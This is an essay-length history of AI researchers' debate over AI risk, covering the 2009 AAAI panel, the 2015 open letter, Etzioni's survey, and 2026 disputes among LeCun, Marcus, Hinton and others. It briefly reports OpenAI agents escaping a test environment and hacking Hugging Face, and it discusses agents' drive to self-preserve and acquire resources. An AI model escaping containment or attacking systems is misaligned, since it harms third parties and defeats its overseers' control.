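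More general ideas lasted better. In 1995, the year of Russell and Norvig's first edition, the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety is a property of a whole system, so making each part reliable is not enough to make the system safe. Her argument did not depend on how advanced AI would be built. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a course page on AI safety, traces two current practices to this work: safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and layered defenses, in which one safeguard can catch what another misses. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources whatever their goals. His argument gave later researchers a specific danger to look for, but they could not use it to determine whether a particular neural network would behave like such an agent.

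In 2000, Ng himself published methods with Russell for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches an agent's behavior and infers the agent's objective. The methods bear directly on Wiener's problem, because people who cannot state their purposes correctly may still reveal them by what they do. They are far from a complete solution, since the same behavior can fit several objectives. Someone who walks to a café every morning may want the coffee, the walk or the company. But the idea became part of Russell's plan for machines that are uncertain about human objectives, and developers later trained chatbots with a related technique that learns from people's judgments which answers to reward. Ng and Russell did this work as ordinary machine learning, with proofs and small experiments, and did not have to forecast when human-level AI would arrive.

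## How the profession answered warnings between 2008 and 2016

Russell and Norvig asked in their textbook what would happen if AI succeeded. The organized profession took up the question only after 2007, when AAAI elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Khatchadourian (2015) writes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, that the society had until then paid almost no attention to the ethical and social effects of AI research. Horvitz had been a friend of I. J. Good, who called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and he noticed that people outside AI were now studying Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. He thought researchers should ask whether they could prevent a bad outcome, even one they considered crazy or improbable.

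### The AAAI panel

Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, who later made the remark about overpopulation on Mars, and Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni, who both responded to Bostrom in person seven years later. Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts the panel discussed, was not a member.

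The panelists talked in three groups, by email and phone, for several months. The first group dealt with the pace of progress, the public's fears and the control of AI. The second looked at nearer-term problems, such as privacy and criminal uses of AI, and the third considered ethics and law, including who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful mistake. Nineteen panelists then met for a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975.

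Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, summarized the results in AAAI's interim report that August. The panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The chairs gave almost no reasons for this skepticism, but Khatchadourian describes some of the open questions behind it. Nobody fully understood what intelligence is or knew whether software could rewrite itself without crippling breakdowns, and no programmer had written code that could substantially improve itself.

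The panel's advice was inconsistent. Some members wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, because technical work would help establish how likely one was. But the same group proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, even though researchers had yet to work out that likelihood.

A simple calculation shows why the definition matters. Suppose a program raises its own ability by 10 points, and each improvement allows another that is 80% as large. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total never exceeds 50. If each improvement is instead 20% larger than the last, the total grows without limit. Both programs improve themselves, but only the second explodes, so a skeptic and a believer may simply be assuming different ratios.

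The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, referred to the field's past only once, when they compared themselves with the biologists of 1975. Those biologists had faced fast, recent developments, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing "given hopes and expectations over the years". Horvitz and Selman used the unmet hopes as evidence about how fast AI moves. They did not mention lost funding or embarrassment, or argue that the warnings must be wrong because earlier promises had been.

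Someone later emailed David McAllester, who had led the long-term group, to ask whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its rationale. McAllester offered no rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI "chain reaction" in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen", he added. He told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". Horvitz also admitted to mixed feelings, although he said that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to lead to a machine that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747.

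The panel's public statement therefore made the profession look more united than it was. A young researcher who read it would have learned that the field's leaders were comfortable, but not that the head of the relevant group disagreed. Horvitz kept working on the subject, and his presentation *100 year study on AI* (2016) listed the panel as background to Stanford's long-term study of AI. That study's 2016 report contained the sentence about superhuman robots that Russell criticized.

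### Selman's explanation

Selman told Khatchadourian that the mood in 2009 had been "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." He had given a fuller account in January 2015, in slides for a meeting in Puerto Rico. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panelists thought developments called for careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside AI, and panelists felt they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

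Selman's description is the closest any leader of the panel came to confirming that researchers heard warnings as hype, but it is ambiguous. Calling a claim over-hyped can mean that it resembles the promises that once damaged the field, or only that it goes beyond the evidence. Selman mentions neither winter in his slides. He also describes the warnings as coming from outside the field, and researchers may distrust outsiders for many reasons.

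Five years after the panel, Selman saw a change of sentiment in "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work after more than fifty years. Most techniques for reasoning and planning had depended on being given a description of the surroundings. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team raced in 2005, drove around "blind". Once neural networks could recognize objects and speech, researchers could connect decades of older methods to the real world.

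Selman also credited large collections of data labeled by people, and company teams bigger than any the field had seen. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He noted that researchers had not predicted this advance. Khatchadourian gives an example of the surprise. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. Google announced a network that captioned photographs a month later. (Poggio replied that it did not understand what it saw.)

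The speed of this change is evidence against the AI winters being the main source of the panel's skepticism. Researchers who doubted AI risk because machines could not see had a very good reason to reconsider in 2014, while those who doubted it because of what happened to Lighthill's targets or the expert systems companies had no new reason. But Selman's slides also fit another explanation, that success made the subject less embarrassing because a field that is delivering results has less to fear from talking about larger ones.

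He did not claim that the new mood had produced a plan. He thought researchers could agree on banning autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology that already existed, such as face recognition. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on a system's behavior or a separate AI module that monitors the system while it runs.

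### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The meeting where Selman spoke was held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Outsiders had prompted the 2009 panel but took no part in it, whereas in San Juan they shared the stage with AI researchers. There was one precedent. Russell's slides for the 2013 panel, *Future of AI*, list Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute alongside the former AAAI president Henry Kautz.

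Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, hosted the meeting. He told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organizing committee that included both chairs of the AAAI panel, the two researchers who wrote the leading textbook, the president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and the three founders of DeepMind. The organizers admitted no journalists and forbade participants to share each other's remarks without permission, so a skeptic could take the subject seriously for a weekend without having it reported afterwards.

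They also led up to the most contentious subject gradually. The first morning featured overview talks, including one by Russell on the long-term future of AI, and the late afternoon session covered jobs and the economy. On the second morning, participants discussed whether and when people would create human-level AI, and the organizers asked them to leave questions about machines' goals until later. Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn spoke that afternoon on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The last session, on law, included Dietterich, by then AAAI's president. He was one of at least five members of the 2009 panel who attended.

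The meeting led to an open letter, published on January 11. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) summarizes its argument that, because progress was rapid, the time had come to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. More than 70 people had signed by that day, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The signatories included Dietterich, Horvitz, Russell and Norvig as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Stephen Hawking.

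Signing the letter committed the signers to very little. A researcher who expected human-level AI in 200 years and thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense could still sign because he wanted driverless cars to be reliable. The long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that the signers had come to fear superintelligence. It does show that by 2015 a president of AAAI could sign the same letter as Yudkowsky. The letter's supporters had turned a forecast that cautious researchers distrusted into a research agenda, a kind of work those researchers already respected.

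Some of the remaining disagreement was about tone. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander collected statements from prominent researchers who took the risk seriously and compared them with the skeptics' views. Both groups thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, but the skeptics were less definite about the first point and put more emphasis on the second. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, concluded that both sides agreed "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Alexander had searched for worried researchers with strong published views, so his list cannot show how common they were.

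Money helped too. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research program on keeping AI beneficial. Researchers applied for the money "rather than mock him", in Khatchadourian's words. Vincent Conitzer, for example, received a grant to study how machines could make ethical decisions, such as when a driverless car cannot avoid hurting someone. Bostrom worried that nearer-term problems like this would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", though he also saw value in building bridges.

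The institute used the same mixture of topics at its next large meeting, at Asilomar in January 2017. Alexander attended and wrote about it in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He joked that the researchers could tell their friends they had come to hear about unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be nearby. One of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The speaker described a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too.

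If the story is true, it is a clear example of pluralistic ignorance. But it reached the public third-hand and without names, and a speaker arguing against a taboo had good reason to tell it. Alexander also saw that a conference can create the opposite illusion. He thought this one had convinced everyone that everyone else valued the research, "in a way not entirely constrained" by whether they did.

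### Bostrom at the AAAI conference

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and AAAI had him speak at its 2016 conference in Phoenix. Conitzer could not remember a more controversial speaker at the conference. After the talk, some researchers complained on social media that such a forum gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others defended open-mindedness, but Conitzer saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas.

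The complaint about credibility comes closest to enforcing a norm against speculation, because it was about who should be allowed to address the profession, whatever the speaker said. But the critics were objecting to an invitation AAAI had already made, so by then the norm was too weak to keep the subject out.

Two members of the 2009 panel objected on other grounds. In a panel discussion after the talk, Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said the talk had been "blissfully devoid of any data". The audience laughed in support, and Etzioni quickly acknowledged that the problem made data hard to get. Dietterich doubted that an intelligence explosion of Bostrom's kind would happen and asked what experiments could test the hypothesis.

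Dietterich's request was reasonable, and it resembled the 2009 panel's call for technical work. Nobody could run the whole experiment safely, but researchers could test parts of the hypothesis, for example by measuring whether each gain in a program's ability to design programs makes the next gain easier or harder. Etzioni's remark is less useful as an objection, because the lack of data about machines that do not yet exist is a reason to doubt any forecast about them, including a forecast that they will be harmless.

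In Conitzer's account, neither man mentioned a winter, and Moshe Vardi didn't mention one either in his comparison with the discovery of DNA's structure. Conitzer himself attributed the cool reception to the field's careless early claims. He was well placed to observe his colleagues, but he was inferring their motives, and he noticed other possible motives too. During the same conference, speakers at another scientific meeting called for spending 10% of the AI research budget on AI's effects on society. Conitzer remarked that with funding already tight, this might not make AI researchers "look more kindly" on the people raising concerns. Researchers could have resented the warnings as a threat to current grants without thinking about the grants their predecessors lost.

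### Etzioni's survey

Soon afterwards, Etzioni set out to get some data. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honor for people who have made significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the only question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41%, replied:

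| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two answers and reported that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

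The respondents were eminent and included Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). But Etzioni's question was flawed, and so was the conclusion he drew from it. He had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence would be a threat. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and feared it would end humanity had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in 300 years and looked forward to it.

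Etzioni also asked for a single date range, without probabilities. If all 54 fellows in the largest group had seen a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and an 80% chance that it would take longer, they would naturally have answered "more than 25 years." The published table would have looked the same, even though each fellow saw a one-in-five chance of something Etzioni described as beyond the horizon.

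Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that November. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts were unworried. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. He had written in his book that "it is no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell asked whether Etzioni would also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change because they lie more than 25 years away.

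People worried about AI had made this point before Etzioni ran his survey. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that HLMI would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but called for research to start anyway because making HLMI safe would probably take decades.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's numbers were consistent with the surveys he was trying to refute. *The Road Ahead*, Bostrom's Puerto Rico slides, includes a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050. In 2016 that was 34 years away, and superintelligence would presumably come later. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Walsh agrees that the two sets of dates look similar if "when will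 we achieve it" means "when will it be 90% likely", but thinks Etzioni's question is too ambiguous and his answers too coarse to support many conclusions.

The critics' case also had weaknesses. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers had answered Bostrom's survey, and Walsh notes that the largest group in Bostrom's combined sample, 72 of 170 people, came from a conference on AGI. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That stretches the answers nearly as far as Etzioni did, because someone can expect superintelligent AI without thinking it inevitable.

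In response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still insisted that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. Elsewhere he conceded most of what Dafoe and Russell wanted, though he rejected urgency. *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) quotes him calling dangerous AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over fifty or a hundred years.

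### How far the objectors relied on past hype

Etzioni and the fellows gave mostly technical reasons. Etzioni told Carmichael that superhuman skill at a narrow task such as Go does not carry over to a broad range of tasks. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science test, and none of the 8,000 competing teams scored above 60%. One fellow quoted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* wrote that the human brain had millions of years of evolution behind it, while programs could compete with people only on single problems. Another expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never". The fellow who mentioned Trump attacked Bostrom's motives instead, calling him "a professional scare monger".

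Feigenbaum had been the chief promoter of expert systems before their collapse, so he had more reason than most to think of the winters. He told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away". He did not say whether his own experience had shaped that judgment.

Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, made the clearest appeal to the winters when writing about jobs. After finding that the public expected human-level machines decades sooner than experts did, he wrote that AI had suffered winters when "public expectations did not match actual progress", and that researchers should take care to avoid another. He was arguing for lower expectations about the speed of progress, and did not use the winters to argue that advanced AI would be safe.

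Still, several skeptics treated warnings and promises as the same kind of claim, as the winter explanation requires. Horvitz and Selman described Kurzweil's utopia and the fear of runaway robots as two versions of one "radical" outlook. In O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, Etzioni similarly faulted Kurzweil for optimism without data, and Bostrom and Musk for fear without data. He at least held hopeful and frightening forecasts to the same standard, but a scientist who had never heard of an AI winter could have done so too.

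Etzioni told Khatchadourian "Show me the evidence", but he had not yet said what evidence would be enough. In 2020, according to the forum summary *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed several warning signs that human-level AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. He compared them to canaries in a coal mine. Such warnings are useful only if they leave enough time to respond, and Dafoe and Russell's side had always argued that a solution might take decades to develop.

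## Senior researchers who stayed skeptical and those who changed their minds

By 2026, the dispute that divided AAAI's conference ten years earlier had reached newspapers, television and researchers' blogs. Some of the opponents had once been close colleagues. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In a Fortune interview titled *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) describes LeCun as the only one of the three not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

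The skeptics give four kinds of reasons: the field's record of hype, abilities that machines still lack, harms that AI is already causing, and distrust of the companies building it. Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks have done the most to develop the argument about past hype, and they use it mainly to dispute how soon human-level AI will arrive.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell wrote *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* in mid-2021, soon after forecasts about self-driving cars had conspicuously failed. Several car companies had said they would sell them in 2020, and Elon Musk had promised more than a million. Mitchell compared this failure with the worst case Drew McDermott described in 1984, in which autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" and AI's funding collapses. She expected the cycle of overconfidence and disappointment to continue.

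Many people cite the winters as a warning, but Mitchell tried to explain why researchers keep making the same mistake. She blamed four fallacies about intelligence, including the belief that progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence. People had described Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this belief the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.

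Another fallacy is to assume that what people find hard is also hard for machines. Hans Moravec argued that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, so people do them without noticing the difficulty. Herbert Simon thought everything of interest in cognition took longer than 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother", but recognizing a face turned out to be hard for machines. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine because it requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds.

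Mitchell also counts McDermott's "wishful mnemonics", or hopeful names for programs, as a fallacy. Her remaining fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Researchers who believe this tend to treat the brain's computing capacity as the target. Mitchell quotes Hinton from a book published in 2017, where he says that the largest networks had billions of connections and the brain had trillions, but that "the hardware people will fix that". She responds by citing research on embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract thought depends on the systems that control our senses and movements.

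Of these points, Mitchell uses only the last against warnings about AI. Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and Stuart Russell has imagined a climate-control system that restores the atmosphere by getting rid of people. Mitchell objects that such a machine would be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. She writes that human intelligence seems closely connected to emotions, desires and a shared understanding of the world, and that it is "not at all clear" that anyone could separate them.

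This objection comes from cognitive science, and Mitchell could have made it even if the AI winters had never happened. But a machine could understand what people want without being built to pursue it, just as a swindler often understands his victims' wishes. Evidence about human minds also may not apply to machines that are built differently. So Mitchell's history of AI supports her doubts about timing, but her doubts about danger depend on a separate and weaker argument.

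Her four fallacies explain why researchers might be overconfident, but they cannot show that a particular timeline forecast is wrong. Someone could commit the first-step fallacy about a technique that later leads much further. Her evidence of brittleness and shortcuts is also limited to systems from 2021 and earlier.

### Brooks on hype cycles

Brooks's chapter of the 2025 AAAI report, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, also treats the field's history as a series of cycles. It uses the hype curve developed by the consulting firm Gartner and cites the firm's estimate that, as of November 2024, hype about generative AI had just passed its peak. Brooks thinks the current cycle differs from earlier ones mainly in its audience. Hype used to stay in conference papers and science magazines, but now it reaches the general public, most of whom can't check it.

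The chapter gives two examples of the resulting confusion. People use "AI" as though it referred to one thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and nuclear submarines. Social scientists have also studied what would happen to truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, which did not arrive when forecasters expected.

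Brooks describes researchers who have spent decades in AI as trying to remain "honest brokers" while people "quite new to the field" make unrealistic claims. He comes close to saying that living through earlier cycles improves a researcher's judgment. It may, but people who have watched many projects fail can also come to expect failure too readily.

He writes that all hype bubbles burst because "the essence of hype is that it is beyond reality". That is true by definition, so it gives readers no way to tell in advance whether a forecast is hype. Brooks offers something more useful in an essay of August 2026. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

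- Researchers need ten to twenty years, and sometimes much longer, to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can spread in months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus with AI advertising that was about anything else.
- Software typically takes twenty years or more to come into wide use, and hardware takes longer. Brooks first sat through a talk about a self-driving car on a freeway in 1987, and in 2026 Waymo had a license for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.
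- A technology needs more than fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake that everyone in his examples had made. He applies the same standard to himself in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, also from the summer of 2026, where he writes that he "got sucked into the hype" about sending people to Mars, although his dates had been much later than those of SpaceX's chief executive.

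The essay is a good argument against expecting AI to transform the economy within a few years. It is a weaker reply to warnings about AI risk, which Brooks does not discuss there, because a system can do damage long before it is widely used. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### LeCun and the missing abilities

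LeCun relies less on history. On October 12, 2026, he told a meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, depends on what it has already learned, and does not understand the physical world well enough. He therefore thinks developers need a new kind of system that can perceive its surroundings and predict what comes next. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, which he thinks rules out the sudden appearance of an all-powerful machine.

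LeCun said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Two weeks earlier, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so LeCun concedes a lot by granting that machines do original work in both. He could still reply that a machine with those skills would not understand the world well enough to take it over.

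LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked, but their test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley who now works in Paris, made a similar complaint in an interview with Libération. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he blames bad engineering and says that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

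They may both be right that the company could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but this is only partly reassuring, because a leading developer didn't. Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective also assumes that the machine does what its makers told it.

LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question, because investors who doubt today's language models have more reason to back his alternative. In June 2026, while raising $1 billion for his own AI company, he predicted a "big bubble explosion" among AI companies unless they raised their prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026).

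### Present harms and company motives

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

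The skeptics disagree about why such people issue warnings. Jordan suspects a mixture of naivety and cynicism. He thinks companies preparing to sell shares want to use "we're saving humanity" as an excuse for missing their targets, and he calls their requests for regulation "theater". LeCun thinks the people issuing warnings are sincere but deluded. He told Fortune that frightening the public was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

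Marcus also accepts that many of the warnings are sincere, but thinks they help the companies. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time they hear it. Marcus and LeCun could both be partly right if the warnings attract investors and alarm everyone else. Jordan's theory is harder to apply to Hubinger, since publicly saying that his company has no plan would be an odd way to promote it. The warnings could be true even if companies profit from them.

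Marcus is the clearest case of a researcher who doubts that AGI is near but still takes AI's dangers seriously. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he predicted that nobody would build AGI in 2026 or 2027. He presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but doubts that it would wipe people out. He says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and he argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that humans are too resilient and widely spread for that.

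Yet in the same essay Marcus accuses the leading companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent. He points to harms that AI is already causing and complains that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. On September 29 he said that self-regulation was not enough, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later he warned that AI would cost human lives, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

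Marcus would probably count as a skeptic, but he also wants AI companies restrained. His argument about resilience addresses only extinction. A catastrophe could kill half of humanity, or people could permanently lose control of powerful machines, without the species dying out.

### Hinton, Bengio and the opposite lesson

Hinton had reason to learn the opposite lesson from AI's history, because other researchers had underestimated his approach, neural networks, for decades. In 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert showed that the simple neural networks of the time could solve only limited kinds of problems. The networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple tasks but did not scale up, and Mitchell describes deep learning as a backwater until about 2010. Brooks writes that people declared the approach dead many times while "a few brave, or stubborn, souls persisted". He dates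 its breakthrough to 2012 and credits Hinton with it.

A researcher with that history could reasonably conclude that the experts had been too pessimistic, and that the early networks had mainly lacked data and computing power. Hinton's remark about the hardware people fits this view. By 2017 he expected machines to understand documents at a human level once they were large enough. His public position therefore seems to have changed later on how near or how dangerous such machines are, more than on whether anyone can build them.

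This lesson is no more reliable than the one Brooks draws. Many stubborn researchers have spent their careers on ideas that never worked, and we rarely hear from them. Hinton was right that neural networks would succeed, but that doesn't make him right about what they will do. LeCun worked on neural networks through the same lean years and shared the Turing Award with him, but reached the opposite conclusion about risk. Both men had seen a consensus fail, so that experience alone can't explain why they disagree.

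In Jordan's unfriendly summary, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon. On this account, we could then make many copies and combine what they learn, and their knowledge would grow exponentially. Jordan says that none of these steps is credible, but he does not explain why. The copying step is hard to dismiss, since companies already run many copies of the same model.

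Jordan is kinder to Bengio, saying that he "does things that directly focus on safety". Bengio founded LawZero, which works on safer AI, and was still warning about AI in November 2026, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Both he and Hinton have signed many open letters. Their signatures show what they were willing to endorse, but are poor evidence of what changed their minds, or of whether professional habit or a wish not to think about the danger had held them back.

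Other researchers have become more worried without ever having been skeptics. Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for years and whose concern was not held back by memories of past hype, backed Coxon's warning in September 2026. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

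### How public statements made dissent cheaper

Two open letters in 2023 brought these opinions into public view. One called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The other, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In its introduction, the organizers acknowledged that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. They hoped to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts shared those concerns, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it.

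The organizers of the 22-word statement on AI risk wanted to correct pluralistic ignorance. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out", according to *Ai risk warning 22 word statement google deepmind openai*. Hendrycks was campaigning on AI risk, so he had an interest in describing a large hidden following, as Ben Goertzel did when he described secret AGI enthusiasts in 2006.

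An open letter makes dissent less risky because its organizers collect the names before they publish it. Nobody has to speak first, and a cautious researcher can check who else is signing. After Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, colleagues could no longer easily dismiss the concern as one that only outsiders held. A list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined or were never asked.

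Hinton and Bengio later joined calls for stronger measures, including an October 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence. On October 13, 2026, they were among more than 400 scientists who called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and to keep a record of every failure. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) quotes one signer, David Lie of the University of Toronto, who said the organizers had talked to people in both AI and computer security. As with the 2015 open letter, researchers could sign without having an opinion about when AGI would come. A researcher who agreed with LeCun that the test environments were badly designed could have signed for that reason.

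*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, brought together people who agreed on even less. The signers accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They include Marcus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Paul Rosenbloom, the heads of several groups that want AI development paused, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster technological progress.

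Tom Dietterich also signed. He had sat on AAAI's skeptical panel in 2009 and still doubted in 2016 that there would be an intelligence explosion. In June 2025 he appeared with Brooks and Marcus in a discussion of seventy years of hype, announced in UMBC's *AAAI webinar*. His record shows that a senior researcher can keep objecting to hype and still want the companies held to account. His signature doesn't show that he now expects an explosion, because someone can criticize a company for taking a risk it calls grave without sharing its estimate of that risk.

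People inside the companies may still find it hard to speak openly. In a post that Marcus quotes, Coxon wrote that many of the companies' leaders tone down what they tell journalists "to sound sensible", though he had heard them express fear. If he is right, some of the best-informed people were still hiding their alarm more than three years after the extinction statement, perhaps to protect their companies' reputations more than their field's.

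## What surveys and interviews show about seniority

Brooks and LeCun doubt the warnings about AI, but Hinton and Bengio, who are just as senior, issue them. We therefore can't tell from famous examples whether senior researchers are more skeptical than junior ones. To find out, someone has to ask both groups the same questions. Few people have done this, and they measured seniority in different ways: by age, years in the field, or standing, such as how often other researchers cite a person's work.

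### Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Random selection helps because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may already have strong opinions about it, though the people Gates picked could still decline.

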